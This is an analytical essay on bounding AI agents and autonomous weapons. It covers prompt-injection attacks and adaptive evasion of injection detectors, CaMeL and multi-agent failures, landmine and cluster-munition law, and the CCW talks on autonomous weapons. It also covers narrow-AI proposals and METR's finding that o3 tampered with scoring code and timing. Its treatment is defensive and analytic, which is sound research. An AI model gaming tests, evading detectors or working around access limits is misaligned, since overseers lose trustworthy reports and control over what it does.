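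Four of the 12 were detectors. Attack success was above 90% against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. Many of the texts that succeeded did not look harmful. Some presented the attacker's action as a routine office rule, and a detector strict enough to flag these would also block a lot of normal mail.

The attackers' program received the detector's confidence score, which an outsider would usually not have. Ma and colleagues' program was told only whether an attack had worked, and had six rounds to improve it. This still raised attack success against PIGuard from zero to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini, although it reached only 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rewording does not help in the same way against CaMeL, because its interpreter checks where data came from, regardless of its wording.

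PIGuard and Protect AI's detector also made agents less useful, reducing the number of harmless tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model. Nasr and colleagues would keep detectors as a lightweight filter for crude attacks. That seems right, provided that nobody gives an agent more authority because a detector is screening its mail.

### Permitted actions that do harm

A fixed plan stops a stranger from choosing the agent's actions, but it does not ensure that the actions are wise. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) recounts what happened when Shane Mac, who runs a software company, set up an agent to report each month on his personal bank accounts. He gave it read-only access and told it to post only in a private group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, it posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses in a company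 channel called "Exec-team".

There was no attacker. Mac wanted his agents to read the accounts and post a report, so a list of permitted actions would have included both. The mistake was possible because his agents shared their connections, including one to the company's chat system. Fixing the report's destination by its exact identifier would have prevented it. A CaMeL-style label allowing only Mac to read his bank data would also have prevented it, if someone had thought to write one.

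Labels cannot distinguish a genuine instruction from a malicious one when the user has told the agent to follow whatever a document says. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. Both successful attacks on the agent in *The LLMbda Calculus* were of this kind, and CaMeL's developers excluded such attacks from the threats they tried to stop. A data rule can prevent the theft only by refusing every payment that depends on a file, including genuine ones.

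Lists of permitted commands have a related weakness, because the software compares a command's wording with the list, but the harm depends on the command's effect. Moving a file is usually harmless, but moving a contract to a folder that everyone can open leaks it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that many innocent-looking commands can be unsafe when an agent combines them. Researchers have bypassed such lists in tests. In *The Same Zero*, a check that relied on listed names let through 3 of 576 attacks. The check was still useful because it cut attack success from 4.3% to 0.5% while lowering task success by only 6.9 percentage points.

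The gap between an action's wording and its effect is widest for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A click can log in, delete data or open a malicious website, depending on where it lands, so an owner who permits clicking knows almost nothing about what the agent will do. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to such agents by making the planner write out every branch before it sees the screen. Their plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add a step to the plan, but a fake cookie notice could make the agent follow the wrong branch, as a misleading sign sent a drone to the wrong roof.

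Guarantees can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one to search a database, one to send messages and one to coordinate them. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, but someone had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator included the planted text in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent followed its own plan, but the label on the untrusted text was lost when one agent passed the text to another.

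Across the benchmark, attacks of all kinds succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when CaMeL protected each agent separately. Sending instructions and untrusted data through different channels reduced this to zero, but the agents completed fewer tasks. The further reduction is small, but a company that buys a guarantee will want it to cover the whole team of agents.

### What developers offer in 2026

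OpenAI's main new protection against prompt injection, Lockdown Mode, removes some of ChatGPT's abilities. OpenAI announced it on 13 February, together with labels that warn users about risky features, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026). The mode was at first only for enterprise customers and began to reach personal accounts in June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). This optional mode limits browsing to stored copies of pages and switches off file downloads, live connections to other services, Deep Research and the agent mode in which ChatGPT carries out tasks.

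OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits the network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. OpenAI says planted text can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. Willison (2026) thinks the mode looks really good. He has long warned against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, and Lockdown Mode restricts the last of these. But turning it on also disables the agent, so it offers little to someone who wants their inbox handled.

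Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, advises users not to let Anthropic's Claude send mail without their approval. This is sensible advice for someone at a desk, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that checking each message is much harder through a voice assistant, and that even a careful user may miss data hidden in a draft with non-printing characters.

Some models have become much better at ignoring planted text without any outside defence. In Ma and colleagues' tests, AgentDojo's standard attack worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, only 0.3% of the time. Relying on a figure like this is risky for an owner because it measures resistance to one fixed set of texts. Meta SecAlign allowed only 2% of the standard attacks, but an adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against it 96% of the time.

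## Weapons law that limits what may set off an attack

Governments have agreed in a few treaties to restrict what may set off a weapon. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in October 2025, states agreed in 1907 that sea mines set off by contact must become harmless if their users lose control of them. The ICRC, which promotes the laws of war and helps people caught up in fighting, now wants a treaty that would limit what autonomous weapons may attack, and it draws heavily on what happened with landmines.

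### Mines for people and mines for vehicles

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. It defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The definition sets no weight threshold, and the figures that Moyes gives, 10 kg for anti-personnel mines and 150 kg for anti-vehicle mines, are typical values with no legal force. A tripwire mine, which is set off by a pull instead of a load, can also count as anti-personnel.

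Because the definition depends on what a mine is designed for, governments disagree about anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off. Some of these mines have an anti-handling device, which explodes the mine when someone tries to move it. Others have sensitive fuzes, such as a tripwire or a thin upright rod, that a person walking through long grass can set off by catching the wire or tilting the rod. Article 36 says both features cause concern because they can bring an anti-vehicle mine's target profile too close to that of an anti-personnel mine. Campaigners and some governments say any mine a person can set off by accident is an anti-personnel mine, whatever its maker calls it. Other governments reply that the treaty doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines.

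The campaigners' test is better for preventing injuries, because what sets off a mine determines whom it hurts, and a laboratory can measure that. But it is hard to find a threshold that excludes every person and still catches every vehicle. A small 1,000 kg car presses down with about 250 kg on each wheel. If a designer set the fuze at 300 kg to leave a wide margin above a skipping child, the car might not set off the mine. An army trying to stop tanks could easily accept that, but one facing pickup trucks probably would not.

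Governments tried limiting how mines were used before they tried a ban. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gained a protocol on mines in 1980 and a stricter one in 1996, which required fencing and monitoring and limited how long some mines could stay active. Most states decided that these limits were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997. Anti-vehicle mines were still limited rather than banned. In 2006, 25 states declared that these too should be used only in areas that are marked, monitored by soldiers, and closed to civilians by fences or other barriers.

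In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. ThePrint, an Indian news site, links their withdrawals to threats from Russia, which never joined the treaty. The ICRC had already observed that military powers are reluctant to give up anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do.

### The cluster-munition exemption

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans such weapons, but it exempts those with submunitions that find their own targets, if they meet five conditions:

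- The weapon contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, in case self-destruction fails.

Only the third condition concerns the trigger. The limit on numbers restricts the weapon's authority, and the last two conditions restrict how long it stays dangerous. The ICRC cites legal commentators who take "target object" to mean vehicles or equipment, not people.

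The American CBU-105 shows why the other conditions matter. It releases ten canisters, each carrying four small warheads called skeets. A skeet scans the ground for a vehicle and fires a slug of metal into it from above. If it finds nothing, it is supposed to destroy itself. The CBU-105 therefore resembles the weapons the exemption was meant for, but its 40 skeets put it far over the limit. A coalition led by Saudi Arabia used it in Yemen from 2015. Human Rights Watch found canisters on the ground with unexploded skeets still attached, and reported that some of the weapons had landed near villages. The convention did not bind Saudi Arabia or the United States, since neither had joined it.

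Those skeets failed before they could search, so a more selective sensor would have made no difference. Limiting the number of skeets per bomb would have helped. If 1% of skeets fail independently, a bomb with 40 leaves at least one dud about 33% of the time, and a bomb with nine does so about 9% of the time. Skeets that stay attached to a canister fail in groups, so fewer bombs leave duds, but those that do leave several in one place. The convention requires self-destruction and self-deactivation but sets no maximum failure rate.

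### Judging every possible strike in advance

The ICRC calls a weapon autonomous if, after a person activates it, it selects and attacks targets using its sensors and a general target profile. The weapon need not contain AI, and both mines and the Harpy qualify. Users of these weapons do not choose the particular object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

This creates a difficulty under international humanitarian law, the law on how people may fight wars. Attackers must direct force only at combatants and military objectives, and must not attack if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also do everything feasible to verify the target, minimize civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. An artillery officer can apply these rules to one target at one moment, but the ICRC concludes that the user of an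 autonomous weapon has to apply them beforehand to every strike the weapon might make, whatever sets it off, across the whole area and for as long as it is active.

A commander can consider each potential strike only if there are few of them. Suppose five kinds of object could match a weapon's profile in a district of 30 city blocks, and conditions change every hour. Over a day, the commander would have to consider 3,600 combinations of object, block and hour. With one kind of object, three blocks and one hour, there would be three. This is the main reason the ICRC wants limits on target types, time, area and number of strikes together, since each limit reduces the number of potential strikes.

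The ICRC holds that activating a weapon without knowing what besides the intended target could set it off is an indiscriminate attack, which the law already forbids. A user can compare a library of radar pulses with the civilian radars known to be nearby, but an image detector is much harder to check in this way. The ICRC would therefore prohibit weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and it names weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely examples.

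Its reasoning is strongest for a weapon that keeps learning after launch, because nobody can test in advance how the weapon will change. The reasoning is weaker for a network that stays fixed, because testers can at least measure the network's error rate.

### Objects whose military status is stable

An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or capturing it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship qualifies by its nature. A hill may qualify by location, a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross by purpose, and a hotel where troops are staying by use. The hotel becomes a civilian object again when the troops leave.

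The ICRC wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars, fighter jets and warships. It argues that the status of these objects is unlikely to change between activation and a strike, and that they usually look or sound different from civilian objects. A weapon that responds to the signature of a type of military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one built to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily hit a similar truck full of fleeing civilians.

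The longer a weapon stays active, the more likely it is that a target's status will change. Suppose soldiers requisition civilian lorries for six hours on average, and their use of a lorry is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has lasted. If a lorry is carrying troops when someone activates the weapon, the chance that it is still carrying them t hours later is e^(−t/6). That is 97% after ten minutes, 72% after two hours and 22% after nine hours. A warship will almost certainly still be a warship after nine hours. A strict time limit can therefore partly replace a limit on target types, but it does not protect lorries that look the same and never carried troops.

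Restricting attacks to military objects would also not prevent some of the accidents described earlier. The Patriot radar near Najaf and the Tornado over Kuwait were military by nature, and they belonged to the attackers' own side. The restriction also does not protect people who live next to a legitimate target. Even the clearest military object can fail the second part of the definition. Destroying an abandoned tank, for example, may no longer offer any advantage.

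The ICRC's other proposed limits cover some of these gaps. They would allow autonomous weapons only where civilians and civilian objects are absent, and only within a limited time, area and number of strikes. As far as feasible, a person should supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon needs an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself.

Requiring that civilians be absent would rule out nearly all use in towns. If commanders could always meet this requirement, limiting target types would add little protection for civilians, because no civilians or civilian objects would be there to trigger an attack. But civilians may arrive after the weapon is activated, so the two rules are still worth having together. A family that drives into the area in an ordinary truck is much safer if the weapon is set to attack only tanks.

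### Weapons that people set off

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. A lawful target can become protected within seconds by being wounded or surrendering, and states have not agreed on a gesture for surrender. Belgium and France regard a white flag as a surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a wish to negotiate. A sensor may also produce similar data for a soldier laying down a rifle and one about to raise it.

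Civilians raise a different problem, because they lose protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether they are doing so can depend on their motives. In the ICRC's example, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack a thief who is helping the enemy but not one who wants to sell the weapons for personal gain, though the two thefts could look the same.

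In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* proposed draft wording for the ban. The clause covers weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, the same words as the landmine definition. But it applies to weapons "designed or used" in this way, whereas the landmine definition mentions only design. This would make it harder to defend a weapon that people regularly set off on the grounds that it was designed for vehicles. The clause also covers any target profile that represents a person, so it would apply to a camera that recognises human shapes as well as to a pressure plate.

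The ICRC worries that such weapons might spread to police forces, although human rights law allows officers to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. It also worries that armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

Instead of a ban, a government might argue for allowing these weapons wherever it had kept civilians out. Article 36 lists this option but considers it much weaker, partly because it would not protect soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Moyes's main objection is moral. He thinks it is wrong for a machine to kill anyone, soldier or civilian, for producing certain sensor data.

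He distinguishes this objection from an objection to every death an autonomous weapon causes, since a weapon that attacks tanks will also kill their crews. But a tank crew trying to surrender has the same protection as an infantryman, and a target profile for tanks is no better at recognising the attempt than one for people. Soldiers on foot probably have the stronger claim to a special rule, because they can fall wounded or surrender in many different ways, but the difference is one of degree.

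### When a commander has finished verifying a target

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues that a commander cannot complete the legal work before activating the weapon. He begins with how armies choose their targets in practice.

In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, political leaders first decide which sets of targets planners may consider. Staff then gather intelligence on individual candidates, check that each would be a lawful target and rank them. Finally, the crew carrying out the attack must confirm that what they have found is the approved target. An autonomous weapon takes over only some of the last steps, using a target category that people chose. Sari therefore thinks it misleading to describe target selection as something the machine does alone.

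He then examines the duty to verify targets, which comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC also treats it as customary law. He divides the duty into gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is lawful, and identifying the specific person or object about to be attacked. Because the duty concerns that specific person or object, it lasts until someone or something has made the identification. With an autonomous weapon, this happens after activation.

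Proportionality has the same problem. An attacker can weigh civilian harm against military advantage only once it is clear that the target is a military objective, so if verification is incomplete when the system is activated, the proportionality judgement is incomplete too.

Sari's division also gives a reason to limit target types that does not depend on the ICRC's view of timing. An operator who sends a weapon to look for a certain class of enemy warship can decide in advance that ships of this class are lawful targets, so the weapon only has to identify one. If the operator sends it after lorries carrying troops, the weapon must also determine what each lorry is being used for, because the lawfulness of the attack depends on that use. The second task leaves much more of the legal judgement to software.

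Sari and the ICRC agree that the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after launch and that instructions given in advance are not enough. But the ICRC maintains that only people may make legal assessments, and that for an autonomous weapon they can make them only before activation. If Sari is right, armies must either keep a person able to check each target or accept that the machine carries out part of the duty. Keeping a person in contact with the weapon requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam, as has happened in Ukraine.

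### The case that existing law is enough

At a UN meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate argued that humanitarian law already applies in full to autonomous weapons and that there was no convincing case for further restrictions. The transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* also records his claim that they have big advantages and could significantly reduce harm. He accepted that people must control the weapons but wanted each state to decide how.

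The ICRC's reasoning gives this position some support. The ICRC says its proposals are grounded in existing rules, and it expects a rigorous legal review of a new weapon to lead to many of the same limits. A government that conducts such reviews may reasonably question what a treaty would add.

Another objection is that a fixed list of permitted targets could forbid the less harmful attack. If a rocket launcher mounted on a civilian lorry is firing from a street, an army could shell the street or send a drone that recognises the launcher and destroys it with a small charge. The law already requires attackers to choose the means that minimises civilian harm, where feasible. A rule confining autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature might prohibit the drone but still permit the shelling, depending on how lawyers classify an armed lorry. Britain made a related point at the Geneva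 talks in 2019, saying that new technology could offer smaller and more precise weapons for use in towns. Many governments have already accepted a version of this argument in the cluster-munition exemption, which permits a weapon partly because of its sensors.

This is a serious argument, and the ICRC's rule would have a drawback if machines became reliable at such tasks. But the argument depends on the drone replacing the shelling, and an army might use the drone for additional attacks. A person could also select the launcher on a screen and let the drone follow it, and a drone used this way falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The argument for full autonomy therefore applies mainly where jamming or lack of time prevents a person from choosing the target.

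Another weakness in the claim that existing law is sufficient is that governments disagree about what that law requires. Each government reviews its own weapons, and the advocacy group Article 36 points out that reviewers check only against existing obligations. For example, no explicit rule covers a weapon that develops its own target profile during an attack, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions. A treaty would at least give them the same rule to apply.

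### Storing profiles of what to spare

Article 36 raises a legal objection to storing profiles of protected things, such as ambulances. The law presumes that a person or object is civilian when there is doubt. But software that relies on these profiles can spare only what its designers thought to describe and its sensors recognise. Moyes argues that this shifts the burden onto civilians, who would have to identify themselves as protected.

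For example, designers may not have written a profile for a farm trailer carrying a fleeing family, and the family cannot find out what would count as protected. If fighters learned that a medical emblem such as the red cross stops certain weapons, they would also have a reason to paint it on their own vehicles, and attackers would then have less reason to trust it.

Designers could partly address this by building a weapon that attacks only what it positively recognises as military and uses the protected profiles as an additional check. The family on the trailer would then be safe unless the trailer also matched a target. But Moyes's worry that commanders would attack in riskier places remains. Suppose an attack would normally hit ten civilian vehicles, but the detector spares eight of them. If the commander responds by launching five such attacks instead of one, they will still hit ten civilian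 vehicles.

Moyes suggests that when users estimate the civilian harm an attack might cause, they should not assume that the weapon will recognise civilians and avoid them. In the example, the commander would still have to count ten vehicles for each attack, even if the detector might prevent some of them from being hit. This is a good rule because it keeps the benefit of better sensors without allowing more frequent attacks. Opponents will say that it ignores a real improvement, which would be a reasonable objection for a detector with a long and well-documented record.

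He is less concerned about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because few kinds of protected object are likely to appear there, and they do so in limited and identifiable ways. He still would not want a crew to leave the system running all the time or watch it less closely because of this feature.

### What states agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than ten years. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a few members can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) held 30 days of formal meetings on what the convention calls lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its task was to agree on the elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding.

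The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) recommended that states control a weapon's effects by "restricting the scale of the operation, which includes the types of targets", along with its duration, area and number of attacks. It also recommended that states keep weapons within a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects".

The first clause is weak because it does not specify which types of targets are acceptable. A commander could satisfy it by restricting a weapon to attacking only lorries, or only people with rifles. The second clause goes further, though "military objects" is vaguer than "military objectives by nature", the phrase the ICRC prefers. A lawyer could argue that a requisitioned lorry is a military object while soldiers are using it. Both clauses appeared in a list of measures that countries "should" take, so neither was a prohibition.

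By July 2026 the draft no longer included the restriction to military objects. In its August paper, the ICRC called for the restriction to be restored in its stricter form and objected that the draft also lacked any ban on targeting people. It still considered the rest of the draft good enough to begin negotiating a treaty. For example, the draft prohibited weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit, and called for testing in realistic and varied conditions.

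The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented another revision on 3 September. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he described one of the measures on human control as essentially the language of the group's 2023 report, with some clarification. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises the 2023 report as calling on states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The chair was probably referring to the clause on targets, in which case the 2026 draft kept the general recommendation but dropped the specific one. He had also removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons, because some delegations objected to its treaty-like "shall" and a softer "should" might have weakened existing duties.

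The group also had to settle which weapons the text covered. According to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, the chair put on record that a weapon falls within the description if it can choose its own targets from a category that people have set. He distinguished such a category from a specific group of targets that people have picked, such as a particular enemy formation. The distinction is useful because a Harpy looking for any matching radar clearly falls within the description. He added that a system's capability matters, not its designers' purpose, which avoids the difficulty with the word "designed" in the landmine treaty.

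At the same meeting, Turkey said it would join the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. It added that references to human control did not mean constant direct control at every stage. The group adopted its report that day, and the chair presented it the following week. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria then welcomed the agreement but regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been dropped.

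The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for a binding protocol. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that campaigners counted 98 states as supporting or open to negotiating a binding instrument, but opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and left open whether it would be binding.

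The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty. The compromise commits governments to drafting an instrument, which the previous mandate did not. Supporters of a limit on target types can try to restore the lost clause during those two years, but Russia or the United States could block it again under the consensus rule.

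## Proposals to build only narrow AI

Several writers on AI safety want limits on AI in general that resemble the limits on weapons debated in Geneva. Each system would have a bounded task or domain, and nobody would build a machine able to pursue any goal anywhere. The proposals differ in what they would restrict. Eric Drexler would bound the task, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis proposes bounding the system's abilities, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre would forbid a certain combination of properties. Unlike the designs of landmines and anti-radar missiles, none of these proposals relies mainly on restricting inputs.

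### Bounding the task

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services. A service takes a request, works on it with limited time and computing power, delivers a result and stops. Drexler's main example is a translator, which will translate better if it knows history, psychology and chemistry. He would therefore limit its task to turning one text into another without restricting what it knows.

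Many researchers fear that a capable system with almost any goal will seek money, computing power and protection from being switched off, because these help with most goals. Drexler replies that such drives come from goals that extend indefinitely into the future. A translation system built to do well on the current page gains nothing from owning a data centre next year. He also separates development from use. The product customers receive does not rewrite itself, so engineers can test it thoroughly before release.

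Advice is a harder case than translation, because advice has an effect only if someone accepts it. Drexler argues that developers can optimise a planning system for good advice without optimising it to manipulate the client. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if the client carries it out, and the client accepts an honest description 40% of the time and a flattering one 90% of the time. A system scored on the actual outcome averages 4 points for the honest description and 9 for the flattering one. If its developers instead score it on how well the plan would work once adopted, it gets 10 either way, so flattery doesn't raise its score.

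Drexler wrote before general language models became the usual basis for AI products. The same model can now translate a letter for one user and run another's email. The limit on a system's task therefore often depends on how someone has set up the model, and a user can remove it by connecting more tools and giving the model a longer task. Drexler allowed for broad knowledge from the start, so this doesn't refute him, but it makes his boundary much easier to cross than if each service had its own purpose-built system.

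### Bounding the abilities

Mateusz, in *Bounded AI might be viable* (2025), looks for a fallback in case nobody slows AI down or learns to align very powerful systems in time. The idea is to build systems that are strong in the abilities a job needs but too weak in others to cause a catastrophe. People must also be able to interrupt the system before its effects become unacceptable. The bounds should be tighter outside the chosen domain, because the operators usually have less control there.

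One of the essay's examples is an AI laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs. It may read the literature, design experiments and test compounds on cells or lab-grown miniature organs. It should not be good at persuading people, or know enough computer engineering to copy itself elsewhere. A person or an automated system without AI checks every proposed experiment for safety before it runs.

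Building only narrow AI works best where the useful abilities overlap little with the dangerous ones. The essay's best evidence is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is very useful to biologists but can't persuade people. Software is much harder. The essay calls for a programming agent that writes good code but can't deliberately plant security holes, and it is difficult to see how anyone could train a system to recognise and repair such holes without also teaching it how to make them. Mateusz admits that many domains have this problem, including medical research and driverless cars.

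The essay also presents the uneven abilities of models in early 2025 as reassuring. OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level questions but could not play perfect noughts and crosses. That evidence is now weaker, because general language models have since overtaken systems built specifically for robots in the rankings of robot software described earlier. An unintended weakness may disappear with the next model, so it is a poor safety measure.

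### Bounding the combination

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would prohibit systems that have all three at or above the level of highly capable people, and build what he calls Tool AI instead. The essay's chapter "Engineering the future" gives examples of these tools.

| System | Strong property | Aguirre's view |
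|---|---|---|
| A bot that bids in auctions | Autonomy | Among the least problematic |
| A small language model | Generality | Among the least problematic |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Intelligence | Among the least problematic |
| A system with two of the properties | Varies | Allowed, but needs major efforts to manage |
| Full AGI | All three | Prohibited |

He accepts that tools can be dangerous, but compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. A chainsaw can cut off a leg, but it has no plans of its own. He also accepts that narrow systems may fail in unusual cases that an opponent can exploit, which is how decoys defeat a weapon's target profile.

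Aguirre wants a guarantee that limits the scope of any tool that acts by itself. The guarantee would include a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. The reason matters at least as much as the figure, as Boeing's mistaken assumption about pilots showed with MCAS.

Autonomy and generality are hard to measure, so Aguirre would enforce the ban partly by limiting the computation used to train and run a model, which is easier to count. Governments would set hard caps, and security features in chips would help enforce them. For example, a chip could prove roughly where it is by quickly answering a signed message. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the sender, because no signal travels faster than light. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even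 if they had not been careless.

A cap on computation is a proxy for a limit on capability, and developers can make more capable models without exceeding it. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that needs ten times the permitted amount today would fit under the cap in about two and a half years. He acknowledges this and says that governments might have to lower the cap or regulate capabilities directly. The cap would provide time, which may be very valuable, but it cannot permanently separate safe models from dangerous ones.

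### Passing the test without doing the task

All three authors worry about systems that pursue a goal in ways nobody intended. Aguirre explains why training encourages this. Developers define a numerical score and repeatedly adjust the model to raise it, without telling the model how. This works well when the score captures what the developers want, but otherwise training strengthens whatever raises the score, and the result is specification gaming.

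A simple model shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a system solves a hard programming problem honestly in 20% of attempts, and in one attempt out of 1,000 it tampers with the test instead, which always works. If each round of training makes the system imitate only the attempts that passed, the ratio of tampering to honest work grows fivefold per round. Tampering makes up 38% of attempts after four rounds and 76% after five. If honest attempts succeeded 90% of the time, tampering would still make up less than 0.2% of attempts after five rounds. Real systems also get better at honest work during training, which slows the spread of tampering, but gaming should spread fastest on tasks that are hard to do and easy to fake.

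METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measured reward hacking in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It gave OpenAI's o3 model a set of AI research problems with numerical scores and a broader set of computer tasks. In one problem, o3 had to write a program that ran as fast as possible. It wrote code that searched the running test's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed, and returned that answer. It also interfered with how the program's speed was timed.

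METR found attempts to cheat in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on the research problems and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on the broader set. On one research problem, o3 cheated in every run. When METR asked the model whether the user wanted this behaviour, it answered no ten times out of ten. The model therefore pursued the score even though it could state what the user meant.

These rates describe one model from early 2025 on tasks with unusually exposed scoring, so they should not be treated as estimates for late-2026 models. They do show that the behaviour can be common in a leading model and that its frequency depends heavily on the task.

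### What a narrow task changes

The research problems were very narrow, each with one program to improve and one number to measure the improvement. o3 cheated on them about 40 times as often as on the broader set. METR suspected this was partly because the model could see the whole scoring function. Narrowing a task often means defining success exactly, which gives the system a specific measure to exploit.

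Strong optimisation focuses a system's abilities on the measure of a task, and faking a result may take less effort than producing one. For example, a system can finish quickly by reading the answer from memory. This is a problem for one of Drexler's arguments, that strong optimisation constrains a system by focusing its abilities on the task and discouraging wasted effort.

Drexler could reasonably reply that a service with no access to the test, which only received a program and returned a faster one, could not have read the answer. Removing that access would stop this cheat, but not cheats contained in the output itself, such as a program that is fast only on the kind of data the test uses. Mateusz raises the same danger in drug research, where a search that optimizes too hard could find a compound that looks excellent in the laboratory but turns out to be disastrous. The proposed remedy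 is to stay close to drugs that scientists have already tested and to run full trials afterwards, which reduces the number of surprises but probably also the number of discoveries.

Giving a system a narrow task limits the damage from gaming and makes gaming easier to detect, but does not eliminate it. An engineer who doubts a suspiciously fast program can run it on another machine with fresh data. An instruction like "handle my inbox" has no comparable check, because the owner would have to read all the mail to find out whether the assistant had handled it well. A narrow system's mistakes also stay small only if people check its output before acting on it. If a hospital gives patients whatever compound a drug assistant ranks first, the assistant has great authority even though it is used only in the laboratory.

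### When the rules run out

Some developers draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. They argue that a capable system needs to understand what its rules are for, because nobody can write down every exception. For example, an assistant with a rule to archive newsletters will archive the one in which a bank announces that it is closing the owner's account. Tightening the rule would only cause a different mistake.

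OpenAI adopted much of this view in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models must be able to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The company organised the guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new section explains how a model should use earlier conversations and other context to work out what people want, and that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed rules on style.

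Anthropic had taken a similar approach in January. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a document that explains the company's intentions and reasons so that the model can apply them to unforeseen cases. The document keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous requests, where Anthropic thinks predictability matters more than flexibility.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts for future models.

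The two approaches differ when a rule blocks a harmless job. Suppose an assistant is not allowed to open a colleague's folder containing a report its user needs, but it can read a copy in an old backup. Under Microsoft's draft, it should say that it could not get the report. A model that goes by what its user wants might treat the backup as acceptable, and it could well be right, because the folder may be closed for a trivial reason. But the assistant usually has no information about why the folder is closed. Stopping causes a short delay, while a wrong guess could leak a personnel file. Microsoft's rule is the better default here, provided that the assistant reports the obstacle and asks how to proceed.

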